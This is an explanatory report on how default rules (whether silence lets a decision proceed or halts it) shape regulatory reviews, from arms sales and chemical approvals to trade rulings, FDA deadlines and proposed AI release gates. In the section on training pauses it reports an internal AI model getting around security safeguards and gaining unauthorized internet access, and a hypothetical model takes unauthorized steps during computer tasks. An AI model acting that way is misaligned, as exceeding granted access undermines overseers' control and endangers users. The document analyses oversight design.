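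The new rule decided a case within months. In April 1986, Reagan proposed selling Sidewinder, Harpoon and Stinger missiles to Saudi Arabia. The Senate voted 73 to 22 to stop him, and the House voted 356 to 62. Reagan vetoed the resolution, and in June the Senate voted 66 to 34 to override him, one vote short of two-thirds. The first two votes would have been more than enough under the 1974 rule. The sale went ahead because the law required a larger majority, and the legislators' inertia had nothing to do with it. (Some of them may have voted against the sale more readily because they expected a veto, so the votes under the old rule could have been closer.)

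Even so, Congress's objection changed the sale. On the day of his veto, Reagan said he would remove the Stinger missiles and their launchers from it. In 1981, the House had voted 301 to 111 for a resolution to block his sale of surveillance aircraft to Saudi Arabia. He avoided defeat by giving Congress written commitments, and the Senate rejected the resolution 52 to 48. Counting only blocked sales would miss both concessions.

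Much of the bargaining happens before the formal review period begins. The State Department has long told the responsible committees about major arms sales informally before sending the formal notice, and under a system it introduced in 2012, it does so 20 to 40 days ahead. A member with serious concerns can place a hold. According to the department's inspector general, quoted by the Congressional Research Service, the department generally won't send the formal notice while a hold is in place, although the law allows it to. So one member can delay a sale that majorities in both houses might be unable to stop through the formal process. Most sales that reach the formal stage either met no strong opposition in private or had opponents whom the department decided to overrule.

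The president can also skip the waiting period by declaring an emergency. In May 2019, the secretary of state did this for 22 transfers to Jordan, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates. The Senate passed resolutions against all 22, and the House passed three of them. President Trump vetoed those three, and the Senate failed to override the vetoes. The Biden administration used emergency declarations for sales to Ukraine in 2022 and 2024 and to Israel in 2023.

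Congress can still block a sale after missing the 30-day period, by passing a law at any time until delivery. But the government may sign a contract as soon as the period ends, as the Congressional Research Service (2007) noted, and breaking a signed contract can damage relations with the buyer and cost the United States money. Launching an AI model in stages might have a similar effect. If customers have begun to build products on a model by the time a reviewer raises a doubt, withdrawing it is more disruptive than delaying it would have been.

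### New chemicals

In 2016, Congress reversed the default for new chemicals. Before then, a company that wanted to produce one had to notify the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), and it could begin if the agency didn't act within 90 days. Since 2016, the EPA has had to reach a finding on the chemical's safety before production can start. The deadline is still 90 days, but if the agency misses it, the company has to wait.

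The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported in 2023 that the EPA had typically met the deadline in less than 10% of the reviews it completed between 2017 and 2022. There were 1,163 of these reviews, according to The National Law Review, and the share that took 181 days or more ranged from 53% to 90%. These figures leave out chemicals whose reviews were unfinished, some of which may have waited longest.

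If the EPA had worked at the same speed under the old rule, more than 90% of reviews would have passed the 90-day limit without a decision, and the companies could have started production. Under the new rule, none of those companies could. This difference would arise even if reviewers judged every chemical the same way under both rules.

In practice, the EPA would probably have worked differently. When silence let a chemical through, the agency had a strong reason to deal with the most worrying applications before the deadline. Now it can miss the deadline without letting a dangerous new chemical onto the market, so it has less reason to hurry. Staffing is another likely cause of the delays, since GAO found that the EPA had struggled to recruit and develop the people it needed. The 2016 law also gave the agency deadlines for reviewing chemicals already in use, and it missed most of those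 too. The delays therefore don't show that reviewers put off decisions because silence no longer let chemicals through.

Under the new rule, the agency's silence harms other people more than it harms the agency. Manufacturers told GAO that delays hurt their relations with customers and gave existing chemicals an advantage over new ones, according to JD Supra's *GAO Recommends EPA’s New Chemicals Program Develop a Systematic Process*. That advantage affects safety as well as profits. If a new solvent is less toxic than the one factories use now, each month of review prolongs exposure to the old one. Delaying an AI model could have the same drawback if customers kept using an older model that was easier to misuse.

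The default may also affect what applicants submit. If silence means yes, a company can gain from a thin application that gives the reviewer little to object to. If silence means no, it has more reason to include everything the reviewer might need, but it can only do so if it knows what that is. Manufacturing Dive reported that one manufacturer told GAO it was unsure what to submit because the EPA's guidance dated from June 1997. An incomplete application can then cause a delay that looks like caution by the reviewer.

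### Trade rulings

International trade rulings show that it matters how many countries must object to block a decision. From 1948 until 1995, governments brought trade disputes under the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT). A panel of three or five experts heard each case and wrote a report, which became binding only if the member countries adopted it by consensus, meaning that no country at the meeting formally objected. The report passed if everyone stayed silent, but the losing country could block it alone.

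The World Trade Organization (WTO), which replaced GATT in 1995, still treats silence as a yes but requires more objections to block a report. Member countries now adopt a report unless all of them agree not to. Adoption became almost automatic, because the winning country would have to agree to reject a ruling in its own favor. *Introduction*, an essay on the WTO's later troubles, explains that GATT's rule had effectively let the accused country block a ruling against itself.

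The GATT rule had defenders. In a 1988 debate on reform, the European Economic Community admitted that the veto seemed to make a losing party the judge in its own case, but thought it equally illogical to take away a country's right to block a panel's interpretation of the law. A veto can block mistaken rulings as well as correct ones, and the number of blocked reports doesn't show which kind countries blocked.

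Under GATT, panels and working groups issued 136 reports. The WTO counts 96 as adopted, about 70%, and 41 as not adopted, though these add up to 137. Of the 41, member countries considered 28 without adopting them and never considered another 9. For the remaining four, they only took note of the report or disagreed about whether they had adopted it.

*A Statistical Profile of GATT Dispute Settlement Cases* (Hudec, Kennedy and Sgarbossa, 1993) examined 207 complaints from 1948 to 1989, of which 88 led to a ruling. In 17 of these cases, the member countries never acted on the panel's report, usually because the two sides had settled after reading it rather than because the loser had blocked it.

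Losing countries also complied far more often than their veto would suggest. The rulings found a violation in 68 cases, and Hudec and colleagues could trace the outcome of 67. In 37, the losing country fully removed the offending measure in response to the ruling. In 8 others the measure ended for unrelated reasons, and in 15 the country partly corrected the problem. Only 7 cases, about 10%, ended badly for the winning complainant.

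A formal power to object can therefore go mostly unused for decades. Hudec and colleagues suggest that governments let cases reach a ruling partly because removing a trade barrier can be politically difficult, and a government that has lost a case can blame GATT law for the decision to remove it. A losing government might also have worried that if it used its veto freely, others would do the same when it won.

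But the 90% figure overstates how well the procedure worked. Countries withdrew or abandoned 55 complaints without a ruling or a settlement. In nine of these, Hudec and colleagues had enough information to conclude that the complaint was valid and that the country had dropped it because it expected the procedure to fail. The possibility of a veto may have stopped these complaints even though no country used one.

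The figures also end in 1989, before the busiest years. The WTO's *GATT disputes* lists 316 disputes up to 1995, 92 of them from 1990 onwards. Raghavan (1993) reported that by October 1993, GATT's governing council was hearing that losing countries were delaying the adoption of rulings or failing to carry them out. The voting rule had not changed, so the increase in blocking must have had other causes. The cases may have become more important, or countries less worried about retaliation.

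The WTO's near-automatic adoption of panel reports depended on a second institution. A country that lost a panel ruling could appeal to the Appellate Body, a standing group of judges, and the panel's report could not take effect until they had ruled. But members fill vacancies on the Appellate Body by consensus, so any one of them can prevent an appointment. The United States began blocking new appointments. Its complaints, as listed by Japan's trade ministry (METI), include missed deadlines for deciding appeals and rulings on matters the judges did not need to settle. As the judges' terms ended, the Appellate Body became unable to hear cases, and it has not heard an appeal since 2019, according to *Appeals after the Appellate Body* (Pahis, 2024).

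A country that loses a WTO dispute can now block the panel's report by appealing to a body that cannot rule. The other members adopt the report if the country does nothing, but an appeal leaves the case waiting indefinitely. Governments could have avoided this by letting panel reports stand, but losing countries have generally appealed "into the void", as the IISD's *Ending the WTO Dispute Settlement Crisis* describes. Pahis cites a count by the legal scholar Petros Mavroidis in which parties appealed about 90% of the last 105 panel reports. Because appeals were already routine, a country that blocks a ruling this way may attract less criticism than if it rejected the ruling openly.

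On January 30, 2026, a WTO panel ruled that tax credits in the US Inflation Reduction Act broke trade rules. In February, the United States itself appealed to the empty Appellate Body (Naidu, 2026, *Into the Void*). That same week, it blocked a proposal by 130 countries to start filling the vacancies, the 95th time it had done so (Kanth, 2026, *In a twist, US appeals to Appellate Body that it keeps non-functional*).

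Nineteen members of the World Trade Organization, counting the European Union as one, agreed in 2020 to send appeals to arbitrators instead of the Appellate Body, and seven more had joined by the time Pahis wrote. In 2022 arbitrators decided two appeals in about 90 days or less. One was between Turkey and the European Union, although Turkey had not joined the arrangement. The United States has not joined either, so it can still appeal to the Appellate Body, which has no members to hear the case.

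The WTO never changed its rule for adopting reports, but the rule lost much of its force because a single country could block the filling of vacancies on the Appellate Body. An AI company could run into the same problem without anyone intending it. Suppose a model launches unless a reviewer objects, and an objection holds it until an appeals committee rules. If executives must all agree on who sits on the committee and can't, any objection blocks the launch permanently. Objections would have no effect if the policy instead let the launch go ahead while an appeal was pending. The effect of silence at one review therefore depends on the rules for the other decisions in the process.

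### Approvals just before a deadline

A deadline can affect decisions even when silence means no. A company can't sell a new drug in the United States until the FDA approves it, but the FDA has promised to decide on 90% of applications within 10 months, or 6 months for priority drugs. Average review times fell from 33 months in 1991 to 19 months in 2001, according to KFF Health News' *Medications Approved by FDA Under Deadlines Set by Congress*. No law requires the FDA to meet these targets. If it misses a deadline, the drug stays off the market and the delay counts against the 90% target.

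Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn (2008) found that drugs the FDA approved shortly before a deadline later had more safety problems, and suggested that the deadline might have rushed the reviews. The FDA replied that the study's data contained errors. Carpenter accepted this and published revised figures, but said that the FDA's own records also had errors and that the study's conclusion still held.

In the revised figures for drugs approved from 1993 to 2005, 15% of the 88 drugs approved close to a deadline later had a severe safety problem, compared with 5% of other drugs, according to KFF Health News' *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines*. Severe problems included, for example, having to add a "black box" warning, the strongest kind on a drug's label. Fifteen percent of 88 is only about 13 drugs, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to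 24%, and a dispute over the records of a few drugs could noticeably change the result.

Drugs approved just before the deadline may also have had more problems because they were riskier to begin with, if reviewers approved simple drugs early and used all the available time on difficult ones. But if this were the whole explanation, drugs approved after the deadline should have had at least as many problems, since their reviews took even longer. According to KFF Health News, the original study found more problems among drugs approved just before the deadline than among those that got more time. This is some evidence for rushing, but the errors in the original data weaken it.

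The result, if correct, differs from what experiments with short time limits would predict. In the experiments by White and colleagues, people with two seconds to decide stayed with the default more often. If FDA reviewers had responded to time pressure in the same way, they would have left drugs unapproved. They probably didn't because the FDA's target counted decisions, so the agency couldn't meet it by leaving applications unanswered. A refusal would also have met the target, but a reviewer with no clear evidence of harm may find an approval easier to defend. A release panel with a deadline could feel the same pressure, even if the company's policy is to withhold a model when a release request goes unanswered.

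### Separating the law from the psychology

A default can change how many applications go ahead without influencing anyone's judgment. In the earlier hypothetical, panels let through 90 of 100 models under default proceed and 70 of 100 under default halt. Suppose that under either rule the panels approve 70 models, stop 10, and reach no decision on the other 20 before the deadline. Those 20 launch under default proceed and wait under default halt, which accounts for the entire default effect of 20 percentage points.

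More generally, let $q$ be the share of applications that reviewers decide by the deadline, and $a$ the share of those that they approve. Both may depend on the default, so they carry a $P$ for default proceed or an $H$ for default halt. The shares that go ahead by the deadline are

$$R_P = q_P a_P + (1 - q_P), \qquad R_H = q_H a_H,$$

and the difference between them is

$$R_P - R_H = (1 - q_P) + (q_P a_P - q_H a_H).$$

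The first term on the right, $1 - q_P$, is the share of applications that, under default proceed, go ahead because nobody decided. The second is the change in how many applications reviewers actively approve. In the example, the first term is 20 points and the second is zero.

Psychology and other factors can affect both how many applications reviewers leave undecided and how many they approve. Reviewers may leave an application undecided because they keep putting it off, or because they have too many to read. They may approve more applications under one rule because they take the default as advice, or because applicants send in better evidence. Even a complete record of decisions would not be enough to tell these causes apart without information about workload and the quality of the applications.

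The official records are further from a clean test, because each change in the rules altered several things at once. In 1986, Congress kept the meaning of silence the same but raised the number of votes needed for an objection. The WTO did much the same for trade rulings. The 2016 chemicals law reversed the default, but also changed what the EPA had to establish and gave its staff more work. The FDA never changed the default for drug trials, so its records offer no comparison. None of these cases gives an estimate of inertia, implied endorsement or omission bias among the officials involved.

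Official reviews show that the legal effect of a default can be large on its own. When there are too few reviewers, a default of proceeding lets through many applications that nobody has finished reading, and a default of halting creates a queue. The same would happen at an AI release gate even if the reviewers had no bias towards the default. This legal effect is better supported than the psychological effects, which were found in decisions about pensions and prescriptions and would have to carry over to AI releases.

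A low rate of objection is also hard to interpret. The applications may be good, perhaps because applicants expect scrutiny and hold back or repair the bad ones. Or reviewers may lack the time to find faults, or find them but think objecting is pointless. The FDA's holds on biological products, Congress's resolutions and the abandoned GATT complaints suggest that each of these happens in some reviews. A company could learn more by taking a random sample of the models that launched without an objection and having people outside the panel review the same test results with no deadline. If they would have stopped 2 in 100, the panel's silence was probably reasonable. If they would have stopped 20, the panel missed faults or didn't report them, and the company would still have to ask it whether the cause was lack of time, lack of power or reluctance to speak.

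## What happens today if nobody objects to an AI release?

If nobody objects to a new AI model, its developer can usually release it in the United States or the European Union. As of early December 2026, neither has a general rule that developers must get government approval before a launch. But the written rules at OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the leading developers, have required an executive to approve a launch, so a lack of objections inside the company is not enough.

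The table covers existing gates and gates that appear only in bills. "Unclear" marks a detail that is unpublished or unconfirmed.

| Gate | Who must act | If nobody acts | Deadline | Cost of objecting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US voluntary review (June 2026) | The developer, to start a review | The model goes ahead without a review | Up to 30 days of access | The order gives reviewers no power to object |
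| US export licence for two Anthropic models (reported, June 2026) | The Commerce Department, to grant a licence | The exports wait | Unclear | Low, since officials can withhold the licence |
| EU powers over general-purpose models (August 2026) | The European Commission, to restrict a model | The model stays available | None | The Commission must justify its demand |
| American AI Security Act (bill, November 2026) | The National Security Agency, to finish a review | The developer may deploy the model | 30 days, or 60 with an extension | A finished review with recommendations |
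| Anthropic's draft bill (2026) | The government, to ask a court for a block | The developer may release the model | Unclear | A court case |
| Sanders–Casar bill (2026) | The government, to approve the model | The model waits | Unclear | Low, since officials can withhold approval |
| AI Kill Switch Act (bill, July 2026) | The Department of Homeland Security, to order a shutdown | The model keeps running | Unclear | A decision that the model is too dangerous |
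| Launch at OpenAI (April 2025 rules) | The company's leadership, to approve | The model waits | Unclear | Advisers must persuade leaders who can overrule them |
| Launch at Anthropic (May 2025 rules, since replaced) | Two executives, to approve | The model waits | Unclear | Others must persuade the two executives |
| Anthropic's use of new models in its own research (November 2026) | Unclear | The model waits 14 days, then unclear | 14 days | Unclear |

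### The US government's voluntary review

Executive Order 14409, signed by President Trump on June 2, 2026, gave agencies 60 days to design a voluntary framework with AI developers (Federal Register, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, 2026). Under the framework, a developer can ask whether its model is a "covered frontier model", a label that the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) assigns after classified tests of the model's cybersecurity capabilities. The developer can then give the government access to the model for up to 30 days before it plans to share the model with other "trusted partners". The government also helps choose those partners, partly so that operators of critical infrastructure can strengthen their defenses.

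The order gives the government no formal say in whether a model is released. It contains no procedure for objecting, and its section on frontier models expressly does not authorize a licensing or "preclearance" requirement. Suppose a developer gives the government access to a model on August 2 and plans to share it with partners on September 1 and with the public on October 1. The developer can share the model with its partners on September 1 even if the government's testers are still working or have told the company about a serious fault. The testers would still have a month to persuade the company before the public launch, because the 30 days end when the partners get the model.

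Under this arrangement, the developer's inaction matters more than the government's. If the company never offers access, no review takes place and officials have no chance to raise concerns.

An earlier version of the executive order proposed a 90-day review window, according to Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*, a law firm's summary. The White House postponed a signing ceremony planned for May 21 over concerns that the order could make American companies less competitive, and the final version cut the window to 30 days. The cut reduced how much the testers could learn about a model, but it did not change what happens if they don't object, because the order attaches no consequence to running out of time.

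Officials finished the framework by their August 1 deadline but did not publish it. On August 3, *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the White House would not disclose what was in it, who had seen it or when companies would start using it. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) describes how more than 25 organizations from the left and right asked the White House in September to publish it. The White House had previewed the framework with a selected group of companies and largely left out smaller and open-source developers. It was still unpublished on September 10, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.

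The practical default is therefore unknown. The framework might ask participating companies to wait for an answer, which would delay a release if the government didn't reply, even though the order does not require companies to wait. It might instead treat 30 days without a reply as clearance. *White House reportedly approaches final framework for reviewing frontier models* (Hess, 2026), published shortly before officials finished the framework, listed the exact review process among the open questions, along with whether the framework was truly voluntary. This is a particular problem for small developers, because a company that hasn't seen the procedure can't tell whether an unanswered message means that officials are content, busy or waiting for more documents.

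The government can also influence a launch without any formal procedure. In June 2026, it asked OpenAI to stagger the release of GPT-5.6. A company can refuse such a request, so the formal default is still to proceed. But a company that wants government contracts or fears stricter laws may treat the request as an order and wait for officials to signal that it can continue. Officials could then hold the model back by saying nothing, without having to give reasons or defend a decision in court.

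### The White House accord

On September 29, 2026, Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a one-page accord on safety. National Law Review's *Trump's AI Accord* describes four commitments. Each company should have controls to monitor its models during training and deployment, an internal team to check that the controls work, an outside auditor or evaluator, and an independent board committee to oversee the auditors' reports. The accord is voluntary, sets no penalties, puts no federal agency in charge and creates no process for certifying models.

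As National Law Review describes them, none of these commitments requires a company to wait for an auditor's approval before launching a model, so under the accord it could launch before the audit is finished. The auditor assesses whether the company's controls work, and the board committee is supposed to make sure the company addresses any problems. A company could itself require the committee to read the auditor's report and approve the launch in writing before it releases any model.

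The companies also agreed to embed outside experts who can blow the whistle if they see something going wrong, according to *Trump's AI safety pact revives Biden-era model* (Sanger, 2026). These experts may notice a fault earlier than an auditor who visits once a year, but their warning delays a release only if someone with authority acts on it.

Sanger contrasts the accord with the rules for medicine and aviation, where drug companies can't approve their own drugs and Boeing can't certify its own planes. He also points out that OpenAI and Anthropic need more government approvals to build a data center than to release the models it helps create. If the government doesn't act, construction has to wait, but the company can still release the model.

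### A possible exception for exports

The US government may already have imposed a default halt on two models. *US AI Security Laws Take Center Stage in 2026* (Mills, 2026) reports that the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter in June 2026 requiring export licences for its Mythos and Fable models, after researchers found ways around the models' safety guardrails. According to Mills, this was the first time the United States had applied export controls directly to model weights. This account comes from a minor news site and needs confirmation from Commerce or Anthropic.

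If the report is right, Anthropic would need permission to export the weights and could not send them abroad while its application went unanswered. The executive order would not prevent this, because its disclaimer about licensing covers only its own section on frontier models, and another clause preserves the powers that agencies already have by law. The same model could then face opposite defaults, since Anthropic could launch it at home after 30 days without a response from the government's testers.

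### Europe and California

Under the European Union's AI Act of 2024, developers can put a general-purpose model on the market without prior approval. But they must tell the European Commission about the most capable models, within two weeks of a model meeting the Act's test for "systemic risk". The Act presumes this risk when training has used more than $10^{25}$ computing operations, so the Commission should often hear about a model while it is still in training.

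The Commission's enforcement powers over these models began on August 2, 2026. It can demand documents, evaluate a model, and require the developer to reduce a risk, restrict the model or withdraw it. It can fine a developer that doesn't comply up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. These powers are much stronger than those of the American testers under the executive order, but in both cases the developer can release a model if the regulator says nothing. The Commission has no deadline for clearing a model, and the developer doesn't have to wait for clearance. If the Commission objects after the launch, customers may already rely on the model, and nobody can retrieve published weights.

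California's frontier AI law, SB 53, took effect in January 2026 and relies on disclosure. A developer has to publish a report about a new frontier model before or when it deploys the model. Critics can read the report, but no official has to approve it.

### Bills that would review each model

The American AI Security Act would make federal review mandatory but allow a model's release if the reviewers were late. Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler introduced it on November 10, 2026. According to MeriTalk, a government technology news outlet, developers would have to give the NSA access to the most powerful models before their first release, and again before deploying a substantially modified version. They would also have to provide information about training, safety tests and deployment plans. The NSA would look for capabilities that could enable serious cyberattacks or help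 someone make chemical, biological or radiological weapons.

The review would last 30 days, with one optional 30-day extension, New Jersey 101.5 reported in *NJ congressman wants AI safety checks before powerful models go public* when Gottheimer announced the bill. If a developer gives the NSA access on March 1 and the agency uses the extension, it has until April 30 to finish. If the agency meets that deadline, the developer generally has to carry out its recommendations before deploying the model. The bill permits deployment if the agency doesn't finish in time, MeriTalk reports.

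So a recommendation that arrives on April 29 could hold the model back, while the same recommendation on May 2 might not. The NSA might send recommendations before it has fully worked them out, to preserve its power over the release.

The number of models deployed without a full review would depend mainly on staffing. If the NSA missed its deadline as often as the environmental regulator has for new chemicals, developers could deploy most models without waiting for its conclusions. The NSA would probably do better, because there are far fewer frontier models than new chemicals. But several companies may finish their models in the same month, and the tests may take longer as models become more capable.

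The bill also might not cover the later stages of a rollout. According to MeriTalk, a first release or a substantial modification triggers a review. A company could launch a model to 1% of its customers and then expand to everyone without modifying it. Unless the final law treats expansion as a new deployment, the NSA would have only one chance to object, before anyone knew how the model behaved with real customers.

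Gottheimer argues that outside testing organizations can't replace this review because they lack the capacity and security clearances. That is a reason for the government to do the testing, but it doesn't determine what should happen when the government is late. Congress could keep the NSA as reviewer and require the developer to wait for the agency's answer, at the risk of long delays.

### Going to court or asking permission

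Two other proposals differ more sharply over who has to act. Under a draft bill from Anthropic, the government would have to ask a court to block a model. A bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar would require approval before release. Officials could stop a dangerous model under either bill, but it would take much more work under Anthropic's.

To block a model through a court, officials would have to learn that it was dangerous, agree to object, assemble evidence and persuade a judge. If they failed at any of these steps, the developer could release the model. With an 80% chance of success at each step, given success at the previous ones, the chance of blocking a dangerous model would be

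$$0.8^4 \approx 0.41.$$

These numbers are invented, but they show how modest obstacles can add up to a high chance of release even when officials do fairly well at each one. Under an approval rule, the developer has to complete a similar series of steps, and the model stays unreleased if any step fails. If the developer of a safe model also had an 80% chance of completing each step, it would get approval only 41% of the time on the first attempt.

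The choice between the two bills therefore depends partly on which mistake would do more harm. A court also offers some protection against officials who want to block a model for political reasons, since they would have to justify the block to a judge. Under an approval rule, they could block the model by not replying. Congress could reduce that risk by giving officials a deadline and letting the developer ask a court to force an answer, without treating a missed deadline as approval.

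In an essay of November 30, 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for mandatory testing by government agencies or organizations they license. He also proposed blocking the training or deployment of models that exceed certain capability thresholds without corresponding improvements in safety, according to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026). A law requiring tests could keep release as the default by letting a model launch if no result arrived, or it could bar release until the developer passed the test.

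### Bills that would act on companies or released models

The AI Kill Switch Act concerns models that are already running. The bill would let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to shut down or slow a model that the government considered too dangerous, according to Politico's *House AI ‘kill switch’ bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms* (2026). The bill would also require companies to report incidents and build the technical means to suspend their models. A model would keep running unless the department issued an order.

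Preparing in advance to shut down a model would remove one practical obstacle to objecting, because an official who ordered a suspension wouldn't then learn that the company needed three weeks to work out how. The official would still have to take responsibility for interrupting a service that many people might rely on, and omission bias could make that harder than never approving the service.

Under the FRONTIER Act, licensed outside organizations would assess whether a very large developer's safety framework, governance, risk monitoring and handling of detected risks are adequate (Office of Rep. Trahan, *The Frontier Act*). Assessors could find that a company's launch procedures were weak, but their assessment would not by itself clear or block a particular model.

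Representative Lori Trahan was revising the bill in November and might advance it without her Republican co-author, Jay Obernolte, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). Her changes would expand incident reporting and add audits of AI systems that help build new models.

Any of these bills that hasn't passed when the current Congress ends in early January 2027 will lapse, and its supporters will have to reintroduce it. Democrats will then control both houses, and many of them want tighter rules for AI. Lau and colleagues also describe a proposal from a group of business leaders to let the government halt the deployment of catastrophically risky models. That wording doesn't specify whether a release would go ahead if the government did nothing, because halting a deployment could mean withholding an approval or having to issue an order.

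### Who approves a launch at OpenAI and Anthropic?

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework is the company's policy for models that could cause severe harm. Under the April 2025 version, a staff group called the Safety Advisory Group reviews the evidence about a model and recommends what to do. The chief executive, or someone he designates, makes the final decision and can reject the recommendation. A committee of the board oversees these decisions, and the board can reverse them.

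Under OpenAI's policy, a model does not launch unless the chief executive decides to launch it. Once he wants to launch, the default is to proceed. If the advisory group fails to answer, the leadership can decide without it, under a provision meant to keep the group from blocking a launch by delay. If the board does nothing, the leadership's decision stands.

This arrangement prevents a slow committee from holding up a safe model. It also means that an adviser who needs another week has to persuade the leadership to wait or get the board to step in, because withholding a recommendation doesn't delay the release.

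Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy of May 2025 divided the work in a similar way. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who oversees the policy, decided whether a model's safeguards were good enough. Before going ahead, they had to share their decision and the evidence with the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that elects some of the board's members. Neither body had to approve the decision, so the release could go ahead if both said nothing.

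The same policy committed Anthropic to pause if a model needed stronger safeguards than the company had, even if nobody objected to continuing. In February 2026, Anthropic replaced the policy with version 3.0, which dropped the pledge to pause development. Someone at the company now has to decide that missing safeguards are a good enough reason to stop, whereas the earlier policy had settled this in advance. The change also shows that a company can rewrite any default it sets for itself, which weakens such defaults.

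Companies can stop a launch even when their rules allow it, as OpenAI did in September 2026 when it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra. The written policies don't show how often executives approve a model before their advisers have finished, or how often a board member asks for more time. An outside auditor could find out by comparing the date of each recommendation with the date of the launch decision, and by checking for launches that had no recommendation.

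### Pauses before training and research

Some gates come before a release, when a company decides whether to train a model or use it internally. *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) reports that OpenAI delayed training its most powerful models in September 2026 after an internal model got around security safeguards and gained unauthorized access to the internet. OpenAI held that month that it needed a safety case before training continued. A *safety case* is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use.

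Requiring a safety case makes halting the default, since training can't continue if nobody writes one. The strength of this check depends on who has to accept the safety case. If the team that wants to resume training both writes and approves it, the requirement may add only some paperwork. The check would be stronger if the team had to convince someone who wasn't responsible for the training schedule.

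Anthropic announced its own delay on November 30, moving the start of its latest model's *pretraining*, the first and longest stage of training, from November to January to improve security and alignment. Amodei said that no particular incident had prompted the delay and that Anthropic would extend it if the company wasn't satisfied with its safety progress by January, according to ABC News.

Under that promise, training might start in January unless someone at Anthropic decides that progress has been too slow, or it might start only after someone decides that progress has been good enough. The difference matters only if the assessment is late, because training would then start in the first case but not in the second.

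Amodei called six weeks a substantial delay because American AI companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If a company is three months ahead of its nearest rival, a six-week pause uses up nearly half its lead. An employee who asks for another extension in January would therefore be asking for a large sacrifice, even though the company has promised to consider it. Investors did not visibly react badly to the first delay. Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day of the announcement, although a one-day price change can have many causes.

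Amodei also announced an experimental 14-day waiting period. Lotz reports that after training a model that "advances the frontier", Anthropic will wait that long before using it in research aimed at making future models more capable. The period does not delay the model's public release. It covers only the new model, so researchers can presumably keep working with the previous one.

Lotz does not report what happens on day 15. If Anthropic finishes training a model on March 1, its researchers might get access automatically on March 15, or someone might first have to confirm that the safety tests are complete.

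Amodei described the waiting period as a small first step towards a speed limit, meant to prevent AI systems from building better versions of themselves without human guidance. Automatic expiry would suit that purpose, because slowing development only requires waiting. It would be unsuitable if Anthropic also wanted to use the two weeks to find faults in the model, since the model would go into use whether or not anyone had looked for them.

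Someone also has to decide whether a new model advances the frontier. If Anthropic applies the waiting period only to models classified as advancing the frontier, a model that nobody has classified could go straight into research. The company could avoid this by making every new model wait unless someone certifies that it is no more capable than the last one.

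## How would defaults affect someone deciding whether to object to an AI release?

A reviewer with an ambiguous test result would probably be more likely to let a model launch when launching is the default than when halting is. This is an inference from studies of pensions, prescriptions and questionnaires.

*Do Frontier Models Seek Safety Evidence Before Acting?* (2026) comes close to a direct test, but its subjects are AI models. One of its prompts puts a model in charge of a deployment decision, with the objective of deploying the system successfully. The model gains points for a success, loses points if the system fails after launch, and gets nothing for a delay or cancellation. The prompt also includes how often safety reports on similar projects have found problems worth acting on. The model must choose whether to inspect the safety report on its own system or skip it.

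This test measures whether a model asks for evidence before acting, whereas a release reviewer usually has the evidence and must decide whether to object. The prompt also requires an explicit answer, so the test can't show what happens when the model does nothing. Researchers could test defaults by adding a version in which the model receives the report unless it declines.

### One reviewer under both rules

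Suppose a reviewer named Maya sits on a release panel. The company has tested whether a new model stays within its instructions when it works on a user's computer. The model took an unauthorized step in 3 of 200 tasks, compared with 1 of 200 for the previous model. The increase could be real or due to chance, since the new model's true failure rate could plausibly be anywhere from 0.3% to 4.3%. Maya is uneasy but not certain. The panel's deadline is Thursday, and the company wants to launch on Friday.

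If the release proceeds by default, Maya has to write an objection and defend it. First, she would want to read the records of the three failures, ask the testers whether those tasks were unusual, and perhaps request another 1,000 runs. Like the present-biased saver, she may plan each day to start tomorrow. If she still hasn't started on Thursday evening, the model launches, whereas if the default were to halt, the same procrastination would keep the model inside the company.

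Under default halt, approving a release can still be easier than holding the model back. Signing an approval takes a few seconds, while refusing means answering the launch manager's emails and explaining what further evidence would be enough. Once the manager starts asking, Maya may sign just to settle the matter.

She may also take the default as advice. If the launch is already on the calendar, she might assume that people who know the model better than she does consider it ready. That would be reasonable if the manager had set the date after reading the test results, but not if he had picked it months earlier to coincide with a conference. A rule requiring her approval might have the opposite effect, by suggesting that the company wants proof of safety. But if the company applies the same rule to every model, it isn't evidence about this one.

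The default can change what Maya thinks she would be giving up. If the launch proceeds by default, she may see Friday's launch as settled and objecting as taking something away from her colleagues and customers. If the default is to halt, she may see approval as exposing customers to a new risk for a benefit they don't yet have.

The lottery experiment by Costa-Gomes and Gerasimou suggests that a default can change which considerations seem important. When subjects had no default, about a third chose the riskier of two lotteries with the same average payoff. When the riskier lottery was the default, about two-thirds kept it, although this second group also had a third, inferior lottery to choose from. Among subjects whose reasons the researchers could classify, 31% of the first group cited the largest reward, compared with 68% of the second. Only one subject in the second group mentioned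 convenience. If release reviewers respond similarly, a default of proceeding would lead Maya to think more about the model's benefits and less about the three failures. However, Maya is judging a risk to other people, while the subjects were gambling for themselves.

Finally, she may worry about blame. If she objects under default proceed and further tests find nothing wrong, everyone will know who delayed the launch. If she stays quiet and the model later deletes a customer's files, she will be only one of five people who didn't object. Under default halt, her signature would be on the approval, so refusing to sign would feel safer.

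### How ambiguous must the evidence be?

These pressures matter most when Maya is close to undecided. Let $p$ be the probability, in her view, that the model has a serious fault. Let $H$ be the harm from releasing a faulty model and $D$ the loss from holding back a sound one. If she considered only these consequences, she would hold the model back when

$$pH > (1-p)D, \qquad \text{or} \qquad p > \frac{D}{D+H}.$$

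Now let $c$ be the personal cost to her of departing from the default, including the effort, the awkwardness and the fear of blame. Under default proceed, this cost counts against objecting. Under default halt, it counts against approving. The probability above which she holds the model back is therefore

$$\frac{D+c}{D+H} \ \text{ under default proceed}, \qquad \frac{D-c}{D+H} \ \text{ under default halt}.$$

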